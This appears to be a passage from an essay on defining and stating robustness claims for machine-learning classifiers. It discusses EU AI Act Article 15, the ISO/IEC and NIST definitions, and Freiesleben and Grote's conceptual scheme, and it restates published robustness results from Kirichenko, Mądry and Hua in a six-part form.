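The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the wording of Article 15 but changes how it applies. Products that meet certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on digital products, will count as complying with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. They will not automatically count as complying with its robustness requirements, so a provider needs to know whether a disturbance is a matter of cybersecurity or robustness. This provision would not help the hospital program,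 because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. The Commission may also limit the application of Article 15 where a product's own safety law protects people at least equally well. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027, so the developer of a diagnostic program can't yet be sure how much of the article will apply.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by 21 October 2026. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

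### Definitions in the standards

International standards define robustness only in very general terms. The software quality website arc42 quotes ISO/IEC 25059, which says a robust AI system can "maintain its level of functional correctness under any circumstances". Tamponi and colleagues give nearly the same wording from ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an EU-adopted report on neural networks.

Taken literally, "any circumstances" rules out every classifier that ever makes a mistake, however useful, because one can always imagine a population consisting only of the cases it gets wrong. Freiesleben and Grote make the same point with the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that some population will always lower a model's performance.

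The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a weaker definition from another ISO/IEC document, the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Two hospitals might count as a variety of circumstances, but the definition gives no way to decide whether a fall in accuracy from 0.977 at B to 0.841 at A would be acceptable. A glossary for a later NIST evaluation defines "contextual robustness" by adding real-world contexts and users' expectations, which makes the definition broader but no easier to test.

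NIST's heading for the definition is "robustness or generalizability", as if the two were the same, but Freiesleben and Grote distinguish them. In the usual technical sense, a model generalises if it does well on new cases from the population that supplied its training data. Robustness concerns what happens when something changes.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 is more helpful. It defines stability as the ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input", which separates unchanged outputs from maintained performance. The faulty instrument at hospital A shows why both terms are useful. It changed 12.1% of diagnoses but lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points, so the program was less stable than the small drop in accuracy suggested.

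Software engineers use "robustness" in an older sense. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, part of a reference work on systems engineering, quotes a 2010 standard that describes it as working correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". A classifier with large radii may still lack this kind of robustness and crash on an empty field or a score entered as text.

### Is robustness one concept?

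Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations for why research on robustness is so fragmented. People may want robustness for different purposes, as when the designers of a self-driving car worry about attacks that hardly matter to an epidemiologist. The word may be a loose label for things with no common structure. Or robustness may be reducible to some better-understood concept, in which case nobody needs a separate theory of it. They accept the first explanation and reject the other two. (They also mention that major conferences reward narrow, practical problems, but do not pursue this.)

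They argue that the different uses of "robustness" share a structure and not just a loose label. Their evidence is that their scheme of target, modifier, domain and tolerance fits many kinds of research. One is performative prediction, in which a model's own predictions change the population. For example, if a hospital uses a program to decide who gets a bed, people who distrust algorithms may go elsewhere, so the program is used on different patients from those it was trained on. Another is the stability of the explanations that accompany predictions.

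They argue that robustness can't be reduced to any of several related concepts. Extrapolation means predicting for inputs outside the range of the training data, and it assumes that the relationship between features and classes stays the same. A robustness claim need not assume this, because it can cover label shift, which changes how probable a class is for given features. Ordinary generalisation assumes a fixed population. "Out-of-distribution generalisation" comes closer, but it doesn't specify which new populations count or how large a loss is acceptable, and it applies only to performance. Uncertainty quantification weighs scenarios by probability, which robustness, as they define it, does not.

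That last contrast excludes some work that is called robustness. Scher and Trügler's flip probability and Hornischer's probabilistic notion both weight changes by their likelihood. The scheme can accommodate them if we treat the probability of a flip as the target and the noise level as the modifier, but then the distinction between robustness and uncertainty depends on how we choose the target and modifier.

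Freiesleben and Grote also argue that robustness is a causal concept, because it concerns what would happen if someone changed the modifier. To the objection that a prediction is just a mathematical function of its inputs, they reply that models run on physical machines and that one can study a function by intervening on its inputs. They admit, though, that studying a function this way doesn't require causal language. Such language adds little for a robustness radius but matters more for performative prediction, where the program affects who comes to the hospital.

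A more serious objection is that a scheme this general supports almost no inferences between its cases. If the target, the modifier and the way of measuring the target's movement stay fixed, a proven claim remains true for a smaller domain or a larger tolerance, and two claims with the same tolerance can be joined into one over both domains. Most other inferences need facts beyond the definition. Inferring a radius from an odds-ratio value required a limit on how fast the log-odds change, and inferring accuracy after an instrument fault from robust accuracy required each patient's true class to stay the same. These are facts about the classifier and the population, so analysing the word "robustness" can't establish them.

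Owotogbe and colleagues make this point in practical terms, though not as a criticism of Freiesleben and Grote. They write that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type.

The objection is correct but doesn't refute the claim to unity. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are both distances, even though the definition of a distance doesn't specify how to convert a radius in one to a radius in the other. The conversion factor of √d comes from geometry. Freiesleben and Grote's scheme provides the common language they promise, but it doesn't justify treating the different kinds of robustness as a single quantity that a classifier has more or less of.

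Even the common language tends to become narrower in use. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, restate the scheme so that only a model's performance must stay stable, which leaves out single predictions. They also describe robustness research as experimental, in contrast to work that provides theoretical guarantees. This description fits research on natural shifts but overlooks the verifiers and certificates that prove a prediction stable.

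### Six parts of a precise claim

A claim that readers can check has to specify more than the scheme's four parts:

- what stays stable, and how far it may move
- under which changes
- of what size
- in the worst case or on average
- for which cases
- shown by what evidence

A precise claim for the hospital program is that, among patients drawn half from A and half from B, 76.6% get a correct diagnosis that stays the same under every change in the score of up to 0.5, according to an exact calculation from the assumed distributions of scores. Omitting any part makes the claim ambiguous. If it didn't specify the mix of patients, for instance, the true figure could be anywhere from 69% to 84%.

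Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim similarly and separate it from the evidence for it. In their example, an image classifier must maintain a stated minimum accuracy when test images contain random noise of a stated severity. They drew 43 requirements for auditing such claims from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, but nobody has yet tested whether audits that follow the requirements work better.

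The evidence an auditor can gather depends on access. An auditor who can only send inputs and see outputs can run some attacks or estimate how often noise changes a prediction. A complete verifier also needs the network's weights. Evidence can also go out of date when the provider updates the model or the patients change, so a claim should name the model version and the date of the data.

The form also helps make published claims precise. Two well-known papers make broad claims in their titles: *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by Kirichenko and colleagues, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry and colleagues. Hua and colleagues present the effect of changing prompt templates on language models as minimal. The table restates each claim using a result from the same paper.

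| | Kirichenko and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues | Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays stable | Accuracy | Correct classification of each image | Whether each answer is right or wrong |
| Under which changes | The mix of birds and backgrounds | Pixel values | The prompt template |
| Of what size | Any mix of the four groups | Up to 8/255 per pixel | 12 templates |
| Worst or average | Worst mix | Worst change found for each image | All 12 must give the same result |
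| For which cases | Waterbirds test images | CIFAR-10 test images | 50 questions from each of six benchmarks |
| Shown how | Measured accuracy in each group, at least 92.9% | A 20-step attack, after which 45.8% were right | People graded the answers, and 73% of questions passed |

"Sufficient" in the first title is precise only if a tolerance is stated. If a user requires 90% accuracy in every group, retraining the last layer is sufficient on Waterbirds. It is not sufficient on MultiNLI, where neither that method nor group DRO reached even 80% in every group.

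Mądry and colleagues measured the 45.8% using an attack, so it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, so calling its accuracy stable under these changes means tolerating a loss of at least 41.5 percentage points.

The claim in the table failed for 27% of the questions, so "minimal" doesn't fit Hua and colleagues' result. It would be a fair description if the first row were average accuracy.
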